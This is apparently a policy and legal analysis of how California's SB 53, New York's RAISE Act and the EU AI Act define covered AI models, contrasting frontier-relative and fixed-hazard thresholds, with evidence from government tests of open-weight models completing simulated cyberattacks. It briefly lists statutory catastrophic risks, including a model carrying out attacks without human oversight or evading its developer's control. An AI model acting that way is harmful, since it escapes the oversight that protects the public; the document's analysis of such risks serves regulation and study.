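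These results make a single lag for "cyber capability" hard to defend. They also show that open-weight models can improve abruptly. When CAISI evaluated Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, it found only a modest improvement over an earlier DeepSeek model, particularly in hacking and mathematics. Eight months later, Moonshot's K3 could sometimes complete an attack that no model had completed before April. A regulator that extrapolated from K2 Thinking's modest improvement would have expected this capability much later.

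### From a test result to a danger

The Last Ones is easier than a real attack because nobody defends the network, setting off alarms has no consequences for the attacker, and AISI deliberately included a route to the end. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that K3 can attack small, weakly defended systems if somebody directs it to and gives it initial access. That is a hazard for a small business or a school, but the result doesn't show that K3 could break into a well-defended bank.

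AISI has since built a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security controls and no planted attack route. It reported on 1 December 2026 that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had solved it in every completed run, while OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for these tests, so the results can be compared with those of open-weight models.

The new result also shows how part of a lag can pass before the public knows about the capability. GPT-6 Astra was already at the top of Epoch AI's index in September, about three months before AISI published its findings. Adding 4 to 7 months to September gives January to April 2027 for an open-weight model that can solve Zero Energy. A company that learned of the capability and started preparing in December would have one to four months left. Pilz and colleagues warn of a worse case, in which nobody notices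 a dangerous capability until the model is widely available. Faster testing and publication would give defenders more time even if the lag stayed the same.

In biology, a test result is weaker evidence of danger. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* finds that models now outperform experts with doctorates at answering open-ended questions in chemistry and biology, writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments. These are all forms of advice, and a novice who wants to make a pathogen also needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and may misunderstand good instructions or carry them out badly. The most direct evidence would come from an experiment in which some novices do laboratory work with a model's help and others without it. But recruiting and training people takes months, so better models may well exist by the time the results appear.

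The lag in biology could also differ from the lag in hacking. If companies block dangerous biological questions as strictly as they block hacking requests, a distilled model may be weak in biology too. But much of the relevant knowledge is in published papers that any developer can use for training, and some specialised biological tools need little compute. AISI's report puts the general gap between open and closed models at four to eight months, using data from outside the institute. A legislature should not treat that as an estimate for help with biological weapons, because models with similar general ability may differ more in this area.

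A regulator could track a capability's spread by recording the date on which each company says a model has reached its framework threshold for biology or hacking, but these dates would be hard to compare because each company defines its own thresholds. One may set its threshold at helping a novice reproduce a known weapon, and another at helping an expert create a new one. Companies may also require different evidence. One may announce that a model has reached the threshold as a precaution because its testers cannot rule it out, while another waits for positive evidence. OpenAI's earlier statement that its models were on the cusp of helping novices create known threats was a forecast, not a report that a model had reached a threshold.

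The followers that matter most may never announce that they have reached the level. D, the invented open-weight developer, might have no framework, and E might never have tested its model for the hazard. A list of announcements would then show only the leading companies above the level and wrongly suggest that the capability had not spread. To get comparable dates, regulators have to run the same test on every model, as AISI did with The Last Ones, and keep the test unchanged for years after the leaders have mastered it.

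### Whether the lag will last

The lag may be getting longer. Tom's Hardware reported in late November 2026 that Chinese models, which include many of the best open-weight models, could fall up to nine months behind. The US government had tightened the rules for data centres in Asia that rent computing capacity to Chinese companies, and Zhipu had reportedly delayed new GLM models because it had less access to advanced chips. Anthropic had also strengthened its defences against distillation in October. The nine-month figure is a projection of what these measures might do, and DeepSeek is trying to reduce their effect by moving to chips from the Chinese company Huawei.

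Benchmark gaps measured in the same autumn vary in size. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* cites a Bloomberg Intelligence analysis in which DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 on the LiveBench benchmark and Anthropic's model scored 83.4. The gap had been 9 percent in May. Tom's Hardware compares a different pair of models on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, where Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47. On the fixed index that Raschka uses, those two models scored 368 and 337.

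Percentages like these depend on the scale. On a test with a maximum of 100, scores of 81.1 and 83.4 differ by 3 percent, but the weaker model makes 14 percent more errors. Artificial Analysis had also recently changed its tests in a way that lowered the relative scores of Chinese models. Some of these problems can be avoided by measuring the lag in months between a leading model first reaching a score and the follower matching it. By that measure, K3.1 Pro matched a model only 64 days older, which is hard to reconcile with a general slowdown. However, this is only one model's result on one general index, and the new restrictions may take longer to affect releases.

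A longer lag would help defenders, but it would also shorten the time that a frontier-relative law covers followers after they reach H. If a law covers every model within a year's progress of the best, a follower that reaches H four months after the leader stays covered for another eight months, while one that takes nine months stays covered for only three. A model first completed The Last Ones in April 2026, so under such a law a new model that can do no more than that would not be covered from about April 2027, whether or not the networks it can attack are better defended by then.

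## What SB 53 and the RAISE Act track

Under California's SB 53 and the current version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, a company has duties if it trains a model using more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Most of those duties apply only if it also has more than $500 million in annual revenue. Neither threshold moves with the frontier or measures danger. Yet California's legislature said it wanted to track the frontier, and both states require the largest companies to look for specific dangers that stay the same from year to year.

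### Who has to comply with SB 53

The enacted text of SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. The statute requires a foundation model to have general output, so it does not cover a program that only designs proteins, regardless of how much compute the program used or what it can do.

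The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. If a developer uses 8×10²⁵ FLOP to pre-train a model and releases it, then uses another 3×10²⁵ on reinforcement learning for a second version, only the second version is a frontier model.

The duties fall on a frontier developer, a person who has trained or started to train a frontier model and who has used, or intends to use, enough compute on it to exceed the threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. On the most natural reading, a frontier model can have no frontier developer. If a startup downloads an open-weight model that took 9×10²⁵ FLOP to train and adds 2×10²⁵ of its own, the result is a frontier model, but neither the startup nor the original developer has used 10²⁶ FLOP on it. A court could avoid this outcome by counting the original run towards the startup's total, but the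 words "the person has used" make this harder to argue.

Every frontier developer must publish facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses when it releases a new frontier model. It must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and tell a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. It may not make materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, or retaliate against safety staff who disclose such a risk.

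A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Revenue from any business counts, so Google and Meta exceed the threshold on advertising alone. A large frontier developer must also write, publish and follow a safety framework, summarise its risk assessments when it releases a model, and regularly send the Office a summary of any assessments of the risks from using its models internally.

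Because the test uses the previous year's revenue, a new leader can stay below the threshold for some time. If B, the hypothetical laboratory at the frontier, earned $50 million in 2026 and $2 billion in 2027, it would become a large frontier developer only in January 2028, by which time it could have taken and lost the lead several times.

The civil penalties, up to $1 million per violation, apply only to large frontier developers. If B failed to report an incident, it would break the law, but the Attorney General could not recover a penalty under this provision.

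### The purpose the legislature stated

The statute opens with findings, which explain its purpose but impose no duties. Finding (k) sets a frontier-relative target: it calls for legislation to track the frontier of AI research and warn the public about risks from the most advanced systems, while "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". Finding (n) states that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may in future pose significant catastrophic risk, and that more legislation may then be necessary. The legislature thus foresaw that a frontier-relative threshold might miss some hazardous developers, and left them to later legislation.

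Finding (k) supports relief only for small companies behind the frontier, but the law's revenue test also exempts B, a small company at the frontier, from writing a safety framework. C, a high-revenue company, must write one even though its model is neither at the frontier nor above the hazard level.

The legislature narrowed SB 53 late in the process. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) reports that, after the committee first approved the bill, legislators excluded foundation models below the compute threshold, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. According to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), legislators last amended the bill on 5 September 2025 and held the final vote on 13 September. The committee warned that some groups might not have had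 time to update their positions.

The exclusion of smaller models is surprising because Governor Gavin Newsom had objected to the same feature in an earlier bill. In 2024 he vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers to take precautions against critical harms, not just disclose what they do. The bill covered only models that used more than 10²⁶ FLOP and cost over $100 million to train. His veto message warned that "smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous". A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same compute threshold and excludes specialised models altogether. Because SB 53 imposes lighter duties, exempting smaller models puts the developers it covers at less of a disadvantage to their rivals, but dangerous small models are no easier to find.

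SB 53 also does little to help the state notice that the situation described in finding (n) has arrived. A critical safety incident must involve a frontier model, so harm done with D's open-weight model does not qualify. The statute encourages frontier developers to report incidents involving their smaller models and protects whistleblowers among their employees, but D is not a frontier developer, so neither provision applies to it. California would have to learn about D's model from other sources, such as tests like those AISI and CAISI ran on Kimi K3.

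The question may arise soon, since K3 completed its simulated attack less than ten months after Newsom signed SB 53. Based on Epoch AI's estimate of the compute used to train K3's predecessor, Kimi K2.5, K3 would be a frontier model only if its training took more than 17 times as much. But K3's simulated attack does not establish the significant catastrophic risk that finding (n) describes.

### Recommendations to keep up with the frontier

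Section 22757.14 requires the California Department of Technology to review three definitions every year. The Department must recommend whether and how to update them so that "frontier model" applies to models at the frontier, "frontier developer" to developers who are themselves at the frontier, and "large frontier developer" to well-resourced frontier developers. Only the legislature can make the changes. Earlier versions of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General adjust the law's scope by regulation, and *SB 1047* would have had a state agency update the definition of a covered model every year.

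Two explanations of this review imply opposite changes to the threshold. The law firm Orrick, in *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), treats the review as a protection against scope creep, because more models will exceed 10²⁶ FLOP as computing advances. That is a reason to raise the threshold. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection points out that more efficient training may reduce the compute needed for a model capable of catastrophic harm, which is a reason to lower the threshold or add a different test. The committee also says the Department may recommend criteria based on capability.

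Orrick's explanation fits the section better. The section directs the Department to target models at the frontier, and lowering the threshold to reach D would bring in models behind it. A capability test could still follow that instruction if it identified a leading model whose developer had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP. Such a test would not reach D unless the legislature also changed the target.

The Department must also prefer definitions that are simple, that companies can apply before training, and that outsiders can verify. Compute and revenue meet these conditions much better than tests of dangerous capability. If the Department weighs the criteria as written, it will probably recommend new compute or revenue thresholds before it recommends a new kind of threshold.

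If the legislature kept raising the threshold in step with the frontier, the law would stop covering some hazardous models. Suppose the largest training run reached 5×10²⁷ FLOP and the legislature set the threshold at a tenth of that, 5×10²⁶. B, whose largest run used 3×10²⁶ FLOP, would lose even its basic duties, although its model would be as capable as before. This cannot happen under the present threshold, because the compute used to train a model never falls.

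On its page *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, the California Department of Technology invited public comments on each of the three definitions and said it would review only those it received before 1 June 2026. It also planned information sessions and reserved the right to publish the comments with the commenters' names. The first report is due on 1 January 2027, according to the state's register of agency reports, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. In August 2026, the register listed no report as filed.

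### Where fixed hazards enter

Danger has no role in deciding who must comply with SB 53, but it determines much of what a large frontier developer has to do. Its framework must address catastrophic risk, which the statute defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do one of the following:

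- give expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

These amounts of harm don't change as the best models improve. But the definition depends on society's defences, because it describes an outcome rather than a capability. If vaccines and protective equipment made an attack with a known pathogen unlikely to injure more than 50 people, help with that pathogen would no longer be a catastrophic risk, even without an amendment to the law.

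The wording on cyberattacks covers a model that carries out an entire attack by itself, if the damage is large enough. But it may not cover a model that helps a skilled hacker at every step, even if the damage is just as large, because the hacker provides human oversight.

The statute requires a large frontier developer to follow its framework but lets it decide much of the content, including the hazard level. The developer must describe how it defines and assesses the thresholds it uses to identify capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. Companies can therefore set very different thresholds for the same hazard and all comply. A company may also change its thresholds if it publishes a justification within 30 days of any material change to its framework.

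SB 53 excludes from catastrophic risk any risk from information that a model outputs if the information is publicly accessible in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. Suppose A's model gives instructions for making a toxin. The instructions don't count towards catastrophic risk if they also appear in a published paper, but they do count if the only other source is D's downloadable model. A must therefore still assess the risk even if many other models can output the same instructions.

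The June 2024 draft of SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), had no such protection. It defined a hazardous capability as one that enables certain harms that would be significantly more difficult to cause without a covered model. Once people could download from D an equivalent model that the bill did not cover, causing the harm without A's model would no longer be significantly more difficult. A could then argue that its model had no hazardous capability.

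SB 53 doesn't entirely rule out that kind of argument. The exclusion concerns information, while the main definition requires a model to "materially contribute" to the harm. A could claim that its model contributes little when an equally capable one is free to download. The exclusion's specific reference to foundation models suggests that legislators did not want to excuse a danger because rival models share it, but a court might decide differently about conduct such as hacking. Also, if someone posts D's answer on an ordinary website, the website may count as a source other than a foundation model, even though the information came from one.

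SB 53's whistleblower provisions define catastrophic risk by reference to foundation models of any size. An employee of A who works on safety incidents can therefore report a danger from a small model that A distilled from its largest one. These provisions cover some hazardous models below 10²⁶ FLOP, but only those of companies that have already trained a model above that threshold.

### New York's spending test

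New York began with a different way of identifying large developers. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original RAISE Act in December 2025, and the text is in New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025). It contained no findings about the frontier or about smaller companies. A model was a frontier model if it met either of these tests:

- its training took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million in compute; or
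- its developer produced it by distilling a model that met the test above, at a compute cost of more than $5 million.

The duties applied only to large developers, meaning those that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on compute to train such models. They had to write a safety protocol, report incidents within 72 hours and not deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, caused through weapons of mass destruction or by a model committing crimes without meaningful human intervention. These hazards were fixed, as they are in California.

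The cost condition made the compute threshold higher than it looked. At Erben and colleagues' price of about $7 million for 10²⁵ FLOP, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs only $70 million, and a developer would need about 1.4×10²⁶ FLOP to spend $100 million. The Act used average published cloud prices, which might give a different figure. The cost condition would also have raised the threshold automatically as computing got cheaper, though much more slowly than the largest runs were growing. If the price fell by a factor of 1.35 a year, a developer starting two years later would need about 2.6×10²⁶ FLOP to spend $100 million.

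A spending test also covers new frontier laboratories better than a revenue test does. *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026), by the law firm Skadden, notes that most AI developers do not yet have significant revenue, so the original definition was broader. B spent about $210 million on its largest run at the price above and would have been a large developer under New York's original definition, despite earning only $50 million a year.

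### How far distillation coverage could have reached

The distillation test seems meant to cover followers such as E. The Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) says that the test extended the Act to smaller models derived from large ones, but that the high cost condition narrowed the range of developers covered. Adding the $100 million spending condition leaves almost no developers covered by the test.

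Any company that trains a model costing more than $100 million meets the aggregate spending condition. The condition therefore matters only for companies whose frontier models all qualify through distillation. Such a company would need about twenty distilled models costing just over $5 million each, or a few much more expensive ones, before the Act imposed any duties on it. E spent about $3.5 million at the price used above, so its model would not have qualified as a frontier model. If E doubled its compute, its next model would qualify, but E would have spent only about $7 million of the required $100 million.

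At the same price, the compute Epoch AI estimates for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 would have cost about $4 million. Even if someone proved that Moonshot had made the model entirely by distillation, the model would not have met the $5 million condition.

The definition also limited distillation to supervised learning from a larger model that gave a smaller one similar or equivalent capabilities. A developer might dispute whether a smaller model that acquired only some of the larger one's abilities was similar enough. If the larger model only graded the smaller one's attempts during reinforcement learning, the developer could argue that this was not supervised learning. The larger model also had to meet the 10²⁶ FLOP and $100 million test itself, so a model distilled from an already distilled model fell outside the definition.

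The test would mostly have affected companies like A. If A had distilled its largest model into a cheaper product for $8 million, that product would also have been a frontier model, and A would have had to apply its safety protocol and release duties to it. Covering these models is useful, since a small model can still be dangerous, but the test would have brought in very few additional developers.

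### The amendment of March 2026

The governor and the legislature had agreed to revise the Act after she signed it. According to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, she signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, and the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The text published by the New York State Senate (2026) replaces the original article with one that closely follows SB 53.

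The new definition of a frontier model covers only foundation models and uses California's threshold of more than 10²⁶ operations, including later modifications. It has no cost or distillation test. A large frontier developer again needs more than $500 million in revenue, including that of its affiliates. *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the replacement as narrowing the group with additional obligations. B drops out of that group, and the products that A distils for $8 million are no longer frontier models.

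The change does add some developers at the lower end that would not have met the original cost condition, such as one that trained a model with 1.2×10²⁶ FLOP for $84 million. Such a developer now has the same basic duties as B, including publishing a transparency report and reporting incidents. As in California, New York's civil penalties for breaching these duties apply only to large frontier developers.

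The law firm DLA Piper (2025) compared SB 53 with the original RAISE Act and found it unclear whether any developer would fall under only one of the two laws. The amendment to the RAISE Act removes most of the possible differences in coverage. The Act still applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, and it exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities. A company that sells access across the United States will usually fall under both laws or neither.

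New York copied California's definitions but not the findings that explain them. New York's findings mention catastrophic risks, incident reports and the need for standard disclosures, but contain no equivalent of California's finding (k) or finding (n). A California court could consult finding (k) to decide whether an ambiguous term should cover a small developer behind the frontier. A New York court would have only a general statement that care should be proportional to foreseeable risk, which gives no reason to prefer a frontier-relative threshold over a fixed-hazard one.

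New York's RAISE Act also contains no instruction to keep its definitions at the frontier. From 2028, the office that administers the Act must publish an annual report with any recommended updates to the law. The office could therefore recommend a threshold that tracks a fixed hazard without departing from its instructions, which would be harder for the California Department of Technology. The Act lets the office adopt rules to implement its provisions and consider additional reporting requirements, but it doesn't expressly let the office change who is covered. Unlike the EU, neither state can designate an individual dangerous model below the compute threshold.

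### The performance test that California dropped

An early draft of SB 1047 came closer to covering followers. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* describes a covered model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations or one that "can reasonably be expected to have similar performance capabilities" on common benchmarks. The bill as amended in June 2024 fixed the comparison to a single year. Its test was whether a model had used enough compute to perform as well as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations in 2024.

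This amounts to a threshold in effective compute, with 2024 as the reference year. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, a model trained in 2026 needs about 1.1×10²⁵ FLOP to match a 2024 model trained with 10²⁶. If efficiency improves sixfold each year, it needs about 2.8×10²⁴. D used 1.2×10²⁵ FLOP, so if D trained in 2026, it would be just above the threshold at the slower rate and well above it at the faster one.

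The test tracked a fixed level of general performance, so it had the weaknesses of any general score as a measure of danger. It would also have been hard to apply, because no 2024 model on Epoch AI's list of publicly disclosed models had used 10²⁶ FLOP. Developers would have had to compare their models with one that, as far as the public knew, did not exist, and estimate its scores from those of smaller models.

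E could have disputed whether the test applied to it. Under the later wording, the test was whether the amount of compute was large enough for the expected performance, but E's model performs well because it learned from a stronger one. On a literal reading, E could admit that its model performed as well as the reference and still argue that 5×10²⁴ FLOP would not normally be enough to reach that performance. The simpler wording in the Senate committee's summary would have made that argument harder.

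In June 2024 the legislature replaced SB 1047's performance test with the condition that training cost more than $100 million. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* shows that a later version of the bill kept the same combination of compute and cost. With the change, the bill would cover only developers that spent heavily on training, instead of covering more developers behind the frontier as methods improved.

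Under the June draft, a developer could still claim a limited duty exemption if it gave reasonable assurance that its model did not have a hazardous capability and would not come close to having one. The developer had to allow a margin for safety and for improvements after training, and certify the basis for its claim under penalty of perjury. A company such as C, with an expensive but weak model, could have used this exemption if its model was far enough below the hazard level. SB 53 has no equivalent, so C has to write a framework and can then report that its model did not reach any of the framework's thresholds.

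### The five developers under each law

The table assumes that all five developers offer their models in New York and trained them in 2026 at about $7 million per 10²⁵ FLOP. "Full" means the main duties apply, and "basic" means the only duties that apply are those that cover every frontier developer. For SB 1047, "full" also assumes that the developer has no exemption.

| Developer | Group it belongs to | SB 1047 with the performance test | SB 1047, June 2024 | RAISE Act as signed | SB 53 and amended RAISE Act |
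|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, the leader | frontier and hazard | full | full | full | full |
| B, a new laboratory at the frontier | frontier and hazard | full | full | full | basic |
| C, a rich follower | neither | full, or exempt if clearly harmless | full, or exempt if clearly harmless | full, by about $5 million | full |
| D, an efficient open-weight developer | hazard only | full, if it matches the 2024 reference | none | none | none |
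| E, a small firm that distils | hazard only | disputed | none | none | none |

Four of the five developers have a model above the hazard level. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act require a safety framework from only one of them, A, and from C, whose model is below that level. The original RAISE Act identified the frontier better because it gave B the same duties as A. Only the abandoned performance test had a real chance of covering D.

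| Law or draft | Target in purpose | Target in wording | Group covered in effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Frontier-relative, with followers left for later legislation | Neither: a fixed compute threshold and a revenue test | Rich companies with large training runs, plus basic duties for poorer ones |
| RAISE Act as signed | Fixed hazards in its definition of harm, but no stated choice of developers | Neither: compute, cost and total spending | Large spenders, including B |
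| Amended RAISE Act | Neither stated | Neither: the same tests as SB 53 | The same companies as SB 53, with small differences in scope |
| SB 1047 with the performance test | Fixed-hazard, since its findings concern severe threats to public safety | A fixed level of general performance | A growing group that includes some followers |

For now, SB 53 serves its stated purpose reasonably well. The five companies with the most computing power can all train models above 10²⁶ FLOP, and the public needs information about the risks of their models first. The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* praises the law for relying on disclosure and incident reports instead of approval before release, though one of its concerns is the definition of a frontier model. If California had tried to use this threshold to restrict access to dangerous capabilities, missing D would have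 been a much more serious failure.

The 10²⁶ FLOP threshold will track the frontier less closely over time, even if nobody amends the law. In Kumar and Manning's median forecast, the number of models above that threshold more than triples between the end of 2026 and the end of 2028. As training at that scale becomes cheaper, large companies several years behind the frontier could come under the full duties, and smaller ones under the basic duties. The revenue test will limit how many firms have to write frameworks, but it will exclude firms with lower revenue regardless of how close their models are to the frontier.

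New York's disclosure rules will provide some evidence about this. From 2027, large frontier developers must file a disclosure statement with the state, and the office must publish a list of those that have filed. Researchers will be able to compare the list with the companies whose models lead the benchmarks and those whose models pass tests of dangerous capability. A new laboratory like B could lead the benchmarks without appearing on the list, and models from D and E could pass those tests without either company ever having to file.

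## What the EU systemic-risk rules track

Under the EU AI Act, a developer normally takes on the strictest duties for general-purpose models once it trains one with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, whatever its revenue. The European Commission can also impose those duties for an individual model that used less compute, a power that California and New York lack. But the Act defines the models these duties target by comparison with the most advanced ones, so it is uncertain how far the Commission can use this power against a hazardous model behind the frontier.

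### Definitions tied to the most advanced models

The rules cover only general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a rule of thumb that a model is probably general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A model that can only simulate physical systems doesn't qualify, however much compute its training took. A specialised tool for designing pathogens would probably not qualify either, in which case the Commission could not designate it as posing systemic risk. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

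Under the Act, a developer that puts a model on the EU market is a provider. If the model counts as having systemic risk, the provider must evaluate it, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

Under Article 3(64), a model has high-impact capabilities if its abilities equal or surpass those that the most advanced general-purpose models have shown. Read strictly, this definition covers only models at least as capable as the best one. The plural "models" suggests a larger group, but the Act specifies neither a margin d nor a number of models. It also doesn't specify a date for the comparison, an omission that made the UK government's 2023 definition ambiguous too. The Commission addresses this omission in its guidelines, which say that the required level is expected to change over time and is not "a fixed level of capabilities".

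Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as a risk specific to high-impact capabilities. The risk must also be able to spread at scale and have a significant impact on the EU market, through the model's reach or through its effects on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society.

Together, these two definitions make it hard for the rules to target a fixed hazard. Suppose A's model can help a novice make a known biological weapon, and D's model can do the same a year later, when F(t) − d is already above H. D's model does not match the most advanced models at that time, so it has no high-impact capabilities, and on a literal reading the danger it poses is not a systemic risk. Yet the danger to the public may be greater than it was with A's model, because anyone can download D's.

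A court could avoid this result by reading "specific to" as describing the kind of risk. Help with biological weapons would then remain a systemic risk because it first appeared in leading models. The Commission's summary fits that reading less well, since it describes systemic risks as specific to the most advanced models.

### The presumption above 10²⁵ FLOP

Article 51(1) contains two separate conditions, and a model that meets either one has systemic risk in the Act's sense:

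- it has high-impact capabilities, which regulators should judge with suitable technical tools, including benchmarks; or
- the Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or an equivalent impact, taking into account the criteria in Annex XIII.

Under Article 51(2), a model is presumed to meet the first condition, high-impact capabilities, if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total. Hobbhahn and colleagues designed their combined benchmark score to help the Commission judge capability more directly. Until the Commission adopts such a measure, compute remains the main trigger for the duty to notify.

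A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will cross it. The Commission expects providers to estimate a model's total compute before the main training run begins and to keep monitoring it afterwards. They may use any method that, in their best judgement, is accurate to within 30 percent of the figure they report. A developer close to the threshold could therefore honestly report a figure on either side of it. D's true total is 1.2×10²⁵ FLOP, for example, but D could report 9.5×10²⁴ and not notify.

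Like Erben and colleagues, the Commission leaves out the compute used to train the teacher model in distillation. But it counts the compute used to generate private training data, including data that the developer later discards. E should therefore count the compute its teacher used to generate the answers it collected. If the teacher uses 500 billion parameters per token, each token takes about 10¹² FLOP to produce. E used 5×10²⁴ FLOP for its own training, so the teacher would have to produce about five trillion tokens to bring the total to 10²⁵. A small firm would probably need far fewer tokens, and it could exclude even those from its count by publishing the data.

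Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend the thresholds when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and gives algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as possible reasons. The Commission would do so by a delegated act, which changes details of a law without reopening the whole law. Better algorithms would justify a lower threshold under a fixed-hazard target, but "state of the art" fits a frontier-relative target much better, so the Commission would struggle to justify a lower threshold as a way to cover followers.

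### Designation and reach

Annex XIII gives the Commission seven criteria for designating a model:

- the number of parameters;
- the quality or size of the training data;
- training compute, or related quantities such as cost and energy;
- the types of input and output, with biological sequences as an example;
- benchmarks and other evaluations, including the model's autonomy and the tools it can use;
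- its impact on the EU market through its reach;
- the number of registered end users.

In its Q&A on the Act, the European Commission says that a model's autonomy or tool use can be decisive in designation. This helps with hazards such as hacking, where a model that can carry out an attack alone may be more dangerous than others with similar general scores. The Commission can also specify and update the criteria by delegated act. It could, for instance, name a biological test and a result that would count heavily towards designation, which would come close to setting a fixed hazard level.

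However, the designated model must have capabilities or an impact "equivalent" to those in the first condition of Article 51(1), which refers to the frontier. If the Commission designated D's model because its capabilities were equivalent to high-impact ones, D could point to the large gap between that model and the leading ones. The Commission would have a stronger case if it relied on impact, because a weaker downloadable model that helps novices make weapons could do as much damage as a frontier model. D could reply that Article 3(65) limits systemic risk to high-impact capabilities, but a court would have good reason to reject that argument because it would leave the words "or an impact" with little purpose.

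The same dispute arises over reach. Annex XIII presumes that a model has a high market impact because of its reach if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. That presumption satisfies one criterion but does not by itself put the model in the systemic-risk class. A study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), led by Paul Röttger and Dirk Hovy, would give reach more weight. According to CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk*, the study defines reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model, and argues that wide use alone can make a model harmful to society even if it is not advanced. For example, a slightly biased model could gradually change public opinion if millions of people consult it every day.

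Providers would report their number of users to the Commission's AI Office each month. Those with a few thousand users would be exempt, while a model with millions could face further oversight. Like other user counts, this one would miss D and E, so the number of users is a better basis for duties about bias and misinformation than for those about weapons or hacking.

### Contesting a classification

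Article 52 lets a provider argue, when it notifies the Commission, that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. The Commission accepts two kinds of argument. The first is that the model has no high-impact capabilities, which the provider can support with benchmark results or forecasts. The provider must supply the evidence, and the Commission will consider how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold. C used fifteen times the threshold amount of compute, so it would need convincing results to show that its model lacks these capabilities.

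A provider may instead admit that its model has high-impact capabilities but argue that it poses no systemic risk for other reasons. The Commission refuses to consider safeguards as part of this argument, whether installed or only planned. Safeguards therefore don't take a model out of the systemic-risk class, but the provider can use them to meet the duties that apply to that class. This rule suits open-weight models especially well, because users can remove the safeguards.

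All the duties continue while the Commission considers the provider's argument. If the Commission accepts it, the duties end when it informs the provider. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially, and the Commission may still designate the model later.

D could use this procedure even though its model is above the hazard level. It would compare its model's benchmark scores with the leaders' and argue that its model is not among the most advanced. Under the Commission's interpretation, a model without high-impact capabilities presents no systemic risk, so D would not have to show that its model is harmless in biology or hacking. Neither the Act nor the guidelines set a margin d, so the Commission could respond by counting a wide range of models among the most advanced, although a wider group would be less like a frontier.

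### Whether a model leaves when the frontier moves on

If high-impact capabilities are judged against the most advanced models at the time, a model should stop counting as having them once the frontier moves far enough ahead. In its Q&A *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), the European Commission expected the class of models with systemic risk to change with the state of the art and with society's adaptation to more advanced models. Societal adaptation fits a fixed-hazard target, because a model could leave the class once society had built defences against what it can do.

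The Act provides no simple way for most models to lose their systemic-risk classification. A model's training compute does not fall when a better model appears, so the presumption based on it continues. A provider presents its objections with its notification, and the Commission then considers whether the model is among the most advanced "at the time of notification". Neither Article 52 nor the guidelines describes a later procedure for a provider whose model is no longer at the frontier.

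This could lead to different treatment for equally capable models. Suppose two providers each train a model with 3×10²⁵ FLOP, and the models have the same capabilities. One provider notifies the Commission in 2025, when its model is among the leaders, and the other does so in 2027. The later provider can argue that its model is behind the frontier, but the earlier one has no express right to make the same argument once its model falls behind. The Commission might consider the argument anyway, or a court might require it to, since the definition is relative to the frontier.

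The process for losing systemic-risk status is clearer for designated models. Under Article 52(5), a provider with new reasons can ask for reassessment from six months after designation, and again from six months after a refusal. The Commission decides whether the model still presents systemic risks under the criteria in Annex XIII. D could cite progress at the frontier, better public defences or a fall in the number of users. These reasons relate to different things the rules might track, and the Act doesn't rank them.

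Otherwise, older models would leave the class mainly through a higher threshold. Recital 111, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the Act, describes the number as an initial threshold that should change with technology and industry, according to the text in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V*. If the Commission raised it to 10²⁶ FLOP, both models in the example would lose the presumption. They would remain in the class only if they actually had high-impact capabilities or the Commission designated them.

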